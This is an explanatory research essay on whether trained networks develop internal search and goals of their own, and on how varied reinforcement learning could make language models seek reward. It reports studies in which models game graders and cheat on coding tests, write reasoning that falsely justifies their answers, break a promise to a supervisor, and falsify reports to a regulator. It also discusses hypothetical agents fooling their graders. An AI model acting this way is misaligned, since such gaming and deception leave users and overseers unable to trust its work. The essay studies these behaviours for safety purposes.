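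Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters prepare for a rhyme. If a model plans for a rhyme, the words it writes first should make that rhyme easier to reach. They steered the models toward a new rhyme and found that the steered models were about equally likely to reach it from the lines written under steering as from the original lines. They found clearer planning over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an", and its features for "accountant" helped cause this. The smallest models always wrote "a".

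Much of the disagreement is about how far the earlier words must prepare for the later one before this counts as planning. By any of these standards, the plans researchers have found in language models are short.

### Adding numbers with partial rules

Lindsey and colleagues also found stored rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another group contains the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

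The model also used the rule for 6 and 9 in other contexts, such as predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the rule for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that networks can do arithmetic with many heuristics instead of one general algorithm.

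A small set of reusable rules like these can produce competence that looks general. For example, a table of the 100 possible pairs of final digits gives the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers, however large. But addition doesn't involve choosing between plans, so this is weak evidence about tasks like Sokoban, where a bad early move can make success impossible.

### Whether varied training produces more planning

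If the argument about inner optimizers is right, training on more varied tasks should make planning more likely. None of these experiments tests that prediction. Researchers could test it by training copies of the Sokoban agent on 100, 10,000 and a million different levels, for the same number of steps, and then repeating Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions on each copy.

The existing studies vary model size or the amount of training, not the variety of tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models planned more, and Ma and Rui found that larger models held more information at the line break about the coming rhyme. Bush and colleagues examined one agent at many points during its training and found that its plans appeared at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computing time. Larger networks and longer training could lead to more planning even if the tasks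 were no more varied.

Comparing different kinds of network doesn't settle the question either. Language models learn from far more varied material than a Sokoban agent, yet these researchers found the most complete planning algorithm in the Sokoban agent. This could be because that network loops, or because a board game is easier to decode than language. Sokoban may also be more varied than it looks, since each level needs its own sequence of moves.

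Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan for a particular task if it has the capacity and planning reduces its training error enough. It would then learn to plan for common and important tasks first. The models they studied used different mechanisms for choosing between "a" and "an" and for writing couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the resulting abilities as "piecemeal". If planning usually develops this way, more varied training might produce many separate planning mechanisms instead of one general search procedure.

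Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training still supplies "an" before the model predicts the next word. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model often has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Search in written reasoning

*Searching for Search* points out that a transformer's fixed number of layers rules out any search that needs more steps in sequence than one pass allows. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, avoid much of this limit because they run all their layers again for each word. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 words of working can take up to 80,000 steps in sequence. The text is still a bottleneck, because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the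 word the model writes.

This is enough for a model to search in writing. For example, a user might ask it to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. The model might first write 4 × 8 − 8, then reject it because it leaves out the 7. After a few more attempts, it might find (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. It would then have proposed several candidates, checked them against a stated goal, and kept the one that passed.

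Developers do not have to program this procedure. They can have a model attempt a problem many times, use an automatic checker to identify the correct answers, and apply reinforcement learning to make the reasoning behind those answers more likely. If checking and backtracking lead to more correct answers, training will reinforce them. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its plans with the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning.

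Whether written search counts as inner optimization depends on what one considers the system to be, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the search to be internal. If the system is a single pass through the network, the search happens outside it, and the network only supplies proposals and judgements, as Leela's network does for its search program. If the system is the model together with the text it writes, the search is internal and the objective is written in the text.

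For safety purposes, it makes more sense to treat the model and its text as one system, because together they produce its actions. The procedure also comes from training, unlike Leela's search program. On this view, reasoning models do perform inner optimization, at least when they work through problems like the one above. They also come closer to general-purpose search than any mechanism researchers have found inside the networks, because the same model can look for plans to achieve a wide range of goals that users describe.

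But a goal given in a prompt is not a standing goal of the system. Search written out as text is also easier to study than search in the weights, because people can read it.

The text can be misleading, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal process. Maar and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified it. They take this as evidence that a model can settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning. In that case, comparing options in the text would not influence the choice. Researchers can test for this by changing a step in the written reasoning, such as the result of a check, and seeing whether the answer changes.

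## From a search procedure to a goal of the system's own

A reasoning model that looks for a way to make 24 is pursuing the user's goal, and it will pursue a different one when it gets the next request. The argument's fourth premise requires a goal that lasts from one task to the next and may differ from the base objective.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it expects to bring about some favoured set of outcomes. The consistency requirement helps to locate the gap between a search procedure and a goal of the system's own, because a system that favours whatever the latest user describes is consistent only within each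 request.

### Goals as inputs

Varied training can mean pursuing one goal in many environments or pursuing many goals. A maze agent that always has to reach the exit gets only the first kind of variety, so it loses nothing if its goal is built in. A language model that has to fix a program, then plan a trip, then summarize a contract gets the second kind. If training contained 100 equally common, conflicting goals, an agent that always pursued the same one would succeed 1 per cent of the time. Training for generality therefore selects most directly for search that accepts many goals, and a search procedure can accept any goal without having one of its own. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because the variety that is supposed to produce search also seems to make a fixed goal less likely.

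One reply is that when no instruction supplies a goal, something else must. A navigation app with no destination waits because a programmer made it wait. A trained network produces some output for every input, and if its training always included an instruction, that training never settled what the network should do without one. But the output it produces without an instruction need not serve any goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines robot-control networks that take in camera images and a written instruction. On one set of tasks, a model failed all 500 attempts without a meaningful instruction, although it succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right one. It evidently did not default to the task in front of it, and its behavior may not have been coherent.

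A better reply is that a system learns in training how to interpret its instructions. The words "tidy the room" don't specify which outcomes count as success, so the system needs a test for that. If a clear floor always earned the reward, the learned test might be "nothing visible on the floor", and a robot could pass it by pushing everything under the bed. The user still chooses the goal, but the same distortion could affect every goal that users choose. If a system read every request as "produce something the checker will accept", that reading would function much like a standing goal. This reply is the most persuasive one in the case of language models, because it doesn't require them to ignore what users ask for.

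A goal that never varied in training can also become fixed, even in a system that nominally takes instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model trained with its instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that could read them, because the scenes already showed which task to do. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot instructed to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with random letters. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a model told not to do a task did it in 29 of 30 attempts. Probes could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal activity with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the models used that information only when the scene left the task open.

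These robots may not have acquired a fixed goal. When *LIBERO-PRO* removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. A system searching for a way to get the dressing would presumably have detected that it was missing, so a stored movement explains the behaviour better than a fixed goal would. Not all robot models ignore their instructions, however. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two newer ones reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more to a change of direction, but much less to rewording or to the name of an object that wasn't there.

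Similarly, an agent can have a goal that researchers can change, even if the agent doesn't use that goal in a search. *Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to find and alter the goals of a small agent in a toy open-ended world. The researchers could at least partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes, but they found no long-range reasoning that they could redirect in the same way.

### Why training leaves the goal open

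Even if training gives a system a goal of its own, the reward may fit many goals equally well. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, an objective of 1 for reaching something red gives the same scores. If the agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it goes to the doors if it learned the first objective and to the red objects if it learned the second. It might also fail to cope with the new mazes.

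Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its inner objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly across the situations it might meet later, including further training. If the objectives agree across those situations too, it is "robustly aligned". The corresponding failure in behaviour is goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent made entirely of heuristics could misgeneralize in this way, but it would not be pseudo-aligned, because the term applies only to inner optimizers.

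Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. This affects what experiments can show, since most measure only behaviour. An agent that coherently pursues the wrong thing may not contain search, and researchers could find a search process in a network without learning much about what the network as a whole will pursue.

Greater competence can also make a wrong goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the scoring is systematically biased, better predictions can make the planner better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

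### From CoinRun to a theory of learned preferences

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The game's varied layouts had taught the agent to handle obstacles, but they couldn't teach it to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level, because the coin was always there.

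This agent's training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The actor seemed to have learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location, so even this agent didn't have one simple wrong goal.

In a maze version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This preference for colour isn't enough to infer what an agent will prefer in other settings, so a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training would be more useful.

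Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to provide one. Their agents navigate 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, which gave 108 agents, each with a different training sequence. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 mazes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered in training.

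These agents chose between two objects fairly coherently, even though they had never had to do so in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a bigger difference in scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem, which suggests that which feature matters more depends on details of the objects and the network.

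The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second object's new feature less. In such cases, changing the order of the stages could considerably change the final preferences.

To explain this, Brown and Young use a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training on a tiny model of the agent's preferences instead of on the network. In its simplest form, each feature has a weight, and an object's value v is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. The simulated agent reaches a lone object with probability

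eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training raises this probability by gradient ascent. A term with strength τ favours some randomness, which stops the object's value from growing forever. Training settles when that value equals 1/τ. It changes only the weights of the current object's features.

For example, suppose all weights start at zero and τ is 0.25, so that each stage ends when its object has a value of 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If the next object is a black cross, it already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Training then adds 1 to black and 1 to cross to bring the value to 4.

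| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then black cross | After black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |

This reproduces all three effects. Red keeps its weight, and compared with training on the second stage alone, cross ends up stronger and black ends up weaker. If offered a red diamond and a black diamond, this agent would choose the red one about 73 per cent of the time, although its most recent training was on a black object. Training did not lower red's weight in the second stage because those mazes contained nothing red that the agent could approach by mistake.

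The full method also allows some features to gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted 57 shared settings to a larger set of 298 agents from 190 training sequences, some with irrelevant objects in the mazes. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that remembered only the last stage did worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

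These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for most sequences. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes better than goals such as "be honest". The agents received no instructions. The study is good evidence that preferences can outlast the training that produced them, but it doesn't answer the objection that systems trained on many goals may not need a standing goal.

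### What reward does to a model

If many goals fit the rewards, a system might learn to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against expecting this. In Turner's account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish at the time, so training strengthens routines for recognizing and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it has no evident motive to seize the button, since its existing motives are about rubbish. It may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could turn it into a system that no longer bins rubbish.

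Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects equally strongly for whatever always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Selection alone can't explain why an agent would end up with one of these motives rather than another. This supports half of the fourth premise, that the inner objective may differ from the base objective, but makes reward itself seem less likely to be the inner objective.

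A related view is that trained systems have many drives that depend on context, rather than a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives some evidence for this from a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the situation. It represented its goals redundantly, in many places.

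In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that a separate goal slot is inefficient, because the rest of the system can't specialize and has to keep information that is useless for the current goal. They think talk of an AI's goals usually just summarizes its behaviour, and that even an explicit inner objective may have little influence on what a system does overall. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of causing a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough proposals, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff endlessly clean the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to cancel surgery.

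The example is a good reason to doubt that search always gives a system a coherent aim. But its classifier scores the wording of plans by features associated with past lawsuits. A planner that predicted each plan's outcome and scored that instead would more easily distinguish effective plans from ones that merely looked good. So whether search produces a coherent aim depends largely on whether it uses an accurate world model. Training also matters, because a goal slot is wasteful in a system trained on one goal, but a system trained on thousands of goals would need a lot of separate machinery without it.

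The strongest reply to the picture of many drives is that they can still combine into a stable ranking of outcomes. A planner needs only such a ranking, and it makes little difference whether it comes from one drive or ten. The model that best predicted the choices of Brown and Young's agents gave colours and shapes separate weights, yet those choices fitted a single ranking fairly well. There would be no such ranking if the drives changed completely with the context, and how much they change in large models is an open question.

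Varied training may also strengthen whatever the tasks have in common. Turner acknowledges that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task reinforces its own routines, but both could reinforce thinking about reward. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. His essay covers only certain reinforcement-learning algorithms, and he says he had not analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model.

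A simple case shows how varied training can make reward guide a network's behaviour. A network chooses between two levers, only one of which pays. If the left lever always pays during training, the network can learn to pull left and will keep doing so even if the right lever starts to pay instead. If the paying lever changes from time to time during training, and the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures without any further change to its weights. Such a network follows reward, but it still might not try to interfere with the source of the reward, which is what people usually fear from a system that wants reward for its own sake.

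### Whether more variety rules out dangerous goals

Adding environments can rule out some wrong goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept favouring shields after the monsters had gone. Their training contained enough information to show that shields earned no reward, but favouring them still worked well enough during training. Agents trained on longer episodes met situations without monsters and learned to stop collecting shields.

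Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculate how much of the right kind of variety is enough. Let α be the share of training environments in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is no greater than ε, some policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal perfectly. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, which is in the corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best could produce this mouse.

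The theorem shows only that this can happen, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three small worlds. With ordinary training, the agents needed about 10 per cent of environments to be informative in two of the worlds and about 1 per cent in the third. They did better with a kind of training that keeps returning to environments with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A corner-seeking mouse does badly exactly when the cheese is elsewhere, so such mazes become more common in training. With cheese outside the corner in 1 per cent of mazes, every version of this method they tested produced agents that looked for the cheese. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

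Their proof that ideal regret-based training avoids the problem assumes that the reward is reliable in the environments that matter. Without that assumption, more variety may fail to remove a more troublesome goal.

Extending the red-door example to 1,000 mazes shows why. A grader, perhaps an image classifier, marks one object in each maze as a door, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for ending there. Of these mazes, 900 each contain a red door, and 90 each contain a blue door and a red box. The last 10 each contain a blue door, a red box, and a painting of a door, and the grader mistakenly marks the painting instead of the door. Each agent heads straight for the object that best fits its goal.

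| Agent's goal | 900 red doors | 90 blue doors with red boxes | 10 grader errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach something red | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reach a door | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reach whatever the grader marks as a door | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 |

The three goals score equally on the first 900 mazes. When the blue doors are added, "something red" scores well below the other two. "Whatever the grader marks" never falls behind, because the grader's mark earns the reward. Developers could add doors of every colour and shape without changing this. Adding more mazes in which the grader is wrong would make the intended goal score worse.

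In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, an agent that robustly follows the grader is aligned with the base objective, and the agent that goes to real doors is at best pseudo-aligned. The fault lies in the gap between the base objective and what the developers want, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the inner one. More variety can help close the inner gap without narrowing the outer one.

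A perfect grader would make none of the 10 errors, but then the goals "reach a door" and "reach whatever the grader marks" would score the same in every maze. They would lead to different behavior only if the agent gained some influence over the marks. If it had paint and could fool the grader, an agent with the second goal might paint a door on the nearest wall.

Belrose and Pope would not be troubled by a tie of this kind. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies but might be aiming at small black dots. Varying the ponds would not settle every such question, but they argue that these questions don't need to be settled, because it is enough that the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That answer is fair for frogs and for maze agents with no access to paint. It is less reassuring for a system whose abilities are growing, because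 greater ability puts it in new situations, including ones in which it can influence its grader.

The table also doesn't show which goal training would produce. A maze agent that sees only walls and objects may have no way to represent a grader, and "door" could be much easier to learn. Language models, by contrast, have read a great deal about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers at OpenAI have begun to test whether models follow a grader's preferences when these conflict with those of users or developers.

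## How varied reinforcement learning could favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking means choosing actions by reasoning about what the reward or the grader will favour. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do this in words, for example by noting that a test probably checks only the final number. If the habit increases reward in many environments, training reinforces it in all of them, whereas a skill that helps in one environment is reinforced only there. Varied training could therefore make reward-seeking common even if it starts out rare.

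Models already show certain patterns of reasoning some of the time, and this argument predicts which ones will spread. It doesn't rely on the agent-like structure conjecture. A model could also keep the goal of satisfying the grader through training on many different requests. A model that compared possible answers by their expected scores would be an inner optimizer, with an inner objective close to the base objective.

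### Selection among patterns of reasoning

The argument applies the behavioural selection model. In this model, a cognitive pattern is anything inside an AI that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to high reward, as in Turner's example of a robot that learns to bin rubbish. A motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions the system believes will bring about some outcome. Because those actions can differ greatly between environments, a single motivation can earn reward in many of them.

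Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes two effects of rewarding an action. The model gets better at the behaviour, and it becomes more inclined to act on the motivation behind that behaviour rather than on other motivations. Both effects carry over to similar tasks.

Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level over a generation equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, with a model's answers in place of animals.

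For example, suppose a model writes 100 answers. The 20 that mention the grader receive an average reward of 0.9, and the other 80 average 0.6. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance between the trait and reward is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in average reward, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048. The average reward across all 100 answers is 0.66. If each answer's weight in the next round is proportional to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises by 0.048/0.66, from 20 to about 27 per cent. Real training methods take smaller steps in the same direction.

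A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. For example, answers that mention the grader might also be longer, and the length might be what earns the reward. Mentions of the grader would still become more common, which Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking. They tested their equation on language models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and its estimates closely tracked how common the traits became. So if a model talks about graders more as training goes on, that doesn't show that the talk helps it earn reward.

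### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026), an online essay, applies behavioural selection to many environments at once. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward. Let s be its average reward when it does, which the essay calls the reward-seeking skill, and h its average reward when it doesn't, which the essay calls the local skill. Then

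expected reward = ps + (1 − p)h

Each of these three quantities comes from an underlying number that can take any value, which an S-shaped function (the sigmoid) converts to a value between 0 and 1. Call the underlying numbers u, v and w, in the same order as p, s and h. If training changes each of them in proportion to its effect on expected reward, then in a single environment they change at the rates

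u′ = a · p(1 − p)(s − h)

v′ = b · p · s(1 − s)

w′ = c · (1 − p) · h(1 − h)

The constants a, b and c are learnabilities, which determine how fast training can change each quantity. The product p(1 − p)(s − h) in the first equation is the covariance from the Price equation, so training makes the model reason about reward more often as long as doing so earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two equations, a skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

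With only one environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. Or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to gain one soon. Otherwise, the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and the model ends up earning high reward with little reward-seeking.

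Adding environments changes the result because learning in one environment can transfer to others. Suppose there are N similar environments, and a change in one produces a fraction k of that change in each of the others. Together, these effects multiply learnability by 1 + k(N − 1). The value of k can differ for the tendency to reason about reward, skill at that reasoning, and local skill. Variety favours reward-seeking if the tendency transfers well and local skills don't.

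For a worked case, suppose that the tendency transfers completely, local skill doesn't transfer at all, and a equals c. Hold s at 0.8, start h at 0.2, and stop training when h reaches 0.8, since neither approach then has an advantage. The model begins by reasoning about reward in 1 per cent of its attempts. Dividing the equation for p by the one for h removes time from the calculation and gives these results:

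| Number of environments | Share of attempts with reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 4.3% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 30 | over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because reward-seeking reinforces itself. While it is rare, doubling how often it occurs makes its frequency grow about four times as fast. Once the model reasons about reward most of the time, it gets little practice at the local skill, which then takes much longer to catch up.

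*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of environments above which reward-seeking wins. In this example it is 27, if winning means ending above 50 per cent. If the model starts with reward-seeking in 0.1 per cent of its attempts, the critical diversity is 257, and at 0.01 per cent it is 2,558. When reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs about ten times as many environments to win. The essay reports the same kind of relationship, a nearly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

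This makes the starting frequency very important, because training can't reinforce a habit that the model never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward can act on, so developers might influence the result by changing what a model tends to try before reinforcement learning begins.

### What the toy model assumes

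The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another. It places each at a random point in an abstract space, where nearby environments share more of what the model learns, and gives each its own starting skills and learnabilities. With up to 10,000 environments and three arrangements of the points, greater variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking was an advantage on average and transferred no worse than other skills. The critical diversity again followed nearly straight lines. The number of environments at which reward-seeking took over means little, because the author tuned the scale of each arrangement to give manageable numbers.

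The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. Attempts don't fall neatly into two kinds, reward-seeking may not be a single tendency, and the effects of different environments may not simply add up. A model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward probably also gets better at it when it does think about reward, but the equations leave this out. The author thinks including it would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

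The assumption that reward-seeking earns a model more reward also requires the model to be clever enough to work out what the grader rewards, and the grader to be predictable enough to make this possible. A penalty for long reasoning would discourage reward-seeking, because thinking about the grader makes the reasoning longer.

One reader wanted the model to include how hard skills are to acquire. If a single general skill could replace thousands of local ones, training might converge on it even if it was rare at first, since it would give the same performance for much less effort. But if reasoning about reward works only in combination with local skills, a network has to learn both, and might do better to keep improving the local ones. This repeats the argument from compactness, and the answer depends on how much the general skill can do by itself. For example, knowing that a grader will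 run unit tests doesn't help much with writing code that passes them.

Another reader pointed out that planning ahead is separate from treating the grader as something to influence. A system can plan carefully while taking its reward rule as fixed. A system with no foresight might tamper with its reward by accident, and the extra reward could gradually reinforce the tampering. The spread of reward-seeking is therefore not evidence that search is spreading too.

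Each new environment in the worked case also adds training, so the total amount of training grows with N, and it is unclear whether variety matters or just quantity. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, predicts that even for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model suggests this is because each environment gets a smaller share of the training, as in the 2019 optimization-power model, so local skills lag behind for longer.

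The Apollo paper's main contribution is Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* has to assume how transfer and learning work, and its author thinks the details are not worth pursuing until someone tests them. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the Apollo framework against several reinforcement-learning set-ups, which makes it a better basis for measuring why a trait spread. Whether reward-seeking spreads in a particular training run still depends on how often it appears there and how much it increases reward.

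### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As in the door mazes, a model that follows its grader can look just like one that follows its developers' intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

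The test uses two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy learns that graders prefer comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, while users prefer explicit loops. The other learns the reverse. The documents describe only these preferences, not how other AI systems behave, so the model can't be imitating them. If the first copy uses comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is favouring graders' preferences over users'.

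The researchers had to teach both parts of the contrast because models taught only one party's preference often inferred that others shared it. A model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might therefore use them to please its users. The researchers put the preference in documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, or recognize it as a test.

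To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the original model's existing lean towards the grader, which that version's training had to overcome.

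They then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three aspects of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader increasingly often as training went on. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

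The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, or had more time to recall them because they reasoned for longer. The researchers examined these and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

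| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It broke its promise much less often after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. So it could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

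Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average difference in the use of comprehensions was 86 percentage points in the grader's favour for a version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Cheating is not the same as reward-seeking, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the study, explains that a model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about the grader.

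These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader can control what a model does. They don't show why the model cares about the grader, because the method gives the same result whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself.

### Whether variety was the cause

The four versions of o3 came from different stages of a single run. The later ones had received more training, but not necessarily more varied training. Højmark and colleagues expect grader-tracking to spread because it works in so many environments, but their experiment didn't vary the number of environments.

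The same is true of a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at Apollo and OpenAI, which examined how models reason about being graded or supervised. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that this kind of reasoning increased during the same o3 run. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that what a model wrote about graders often didn't clearly match what it did next. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, an early and a late version of o3 both wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts, even though the late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about graders.

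Some of this reasoning may not appear in the text. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that Anthropic used to read the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5 per cent of sampled attempts, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal patterns that distinguished environments the model could exploit from ones it couldn't, and the distinction grew during training. Suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using it.

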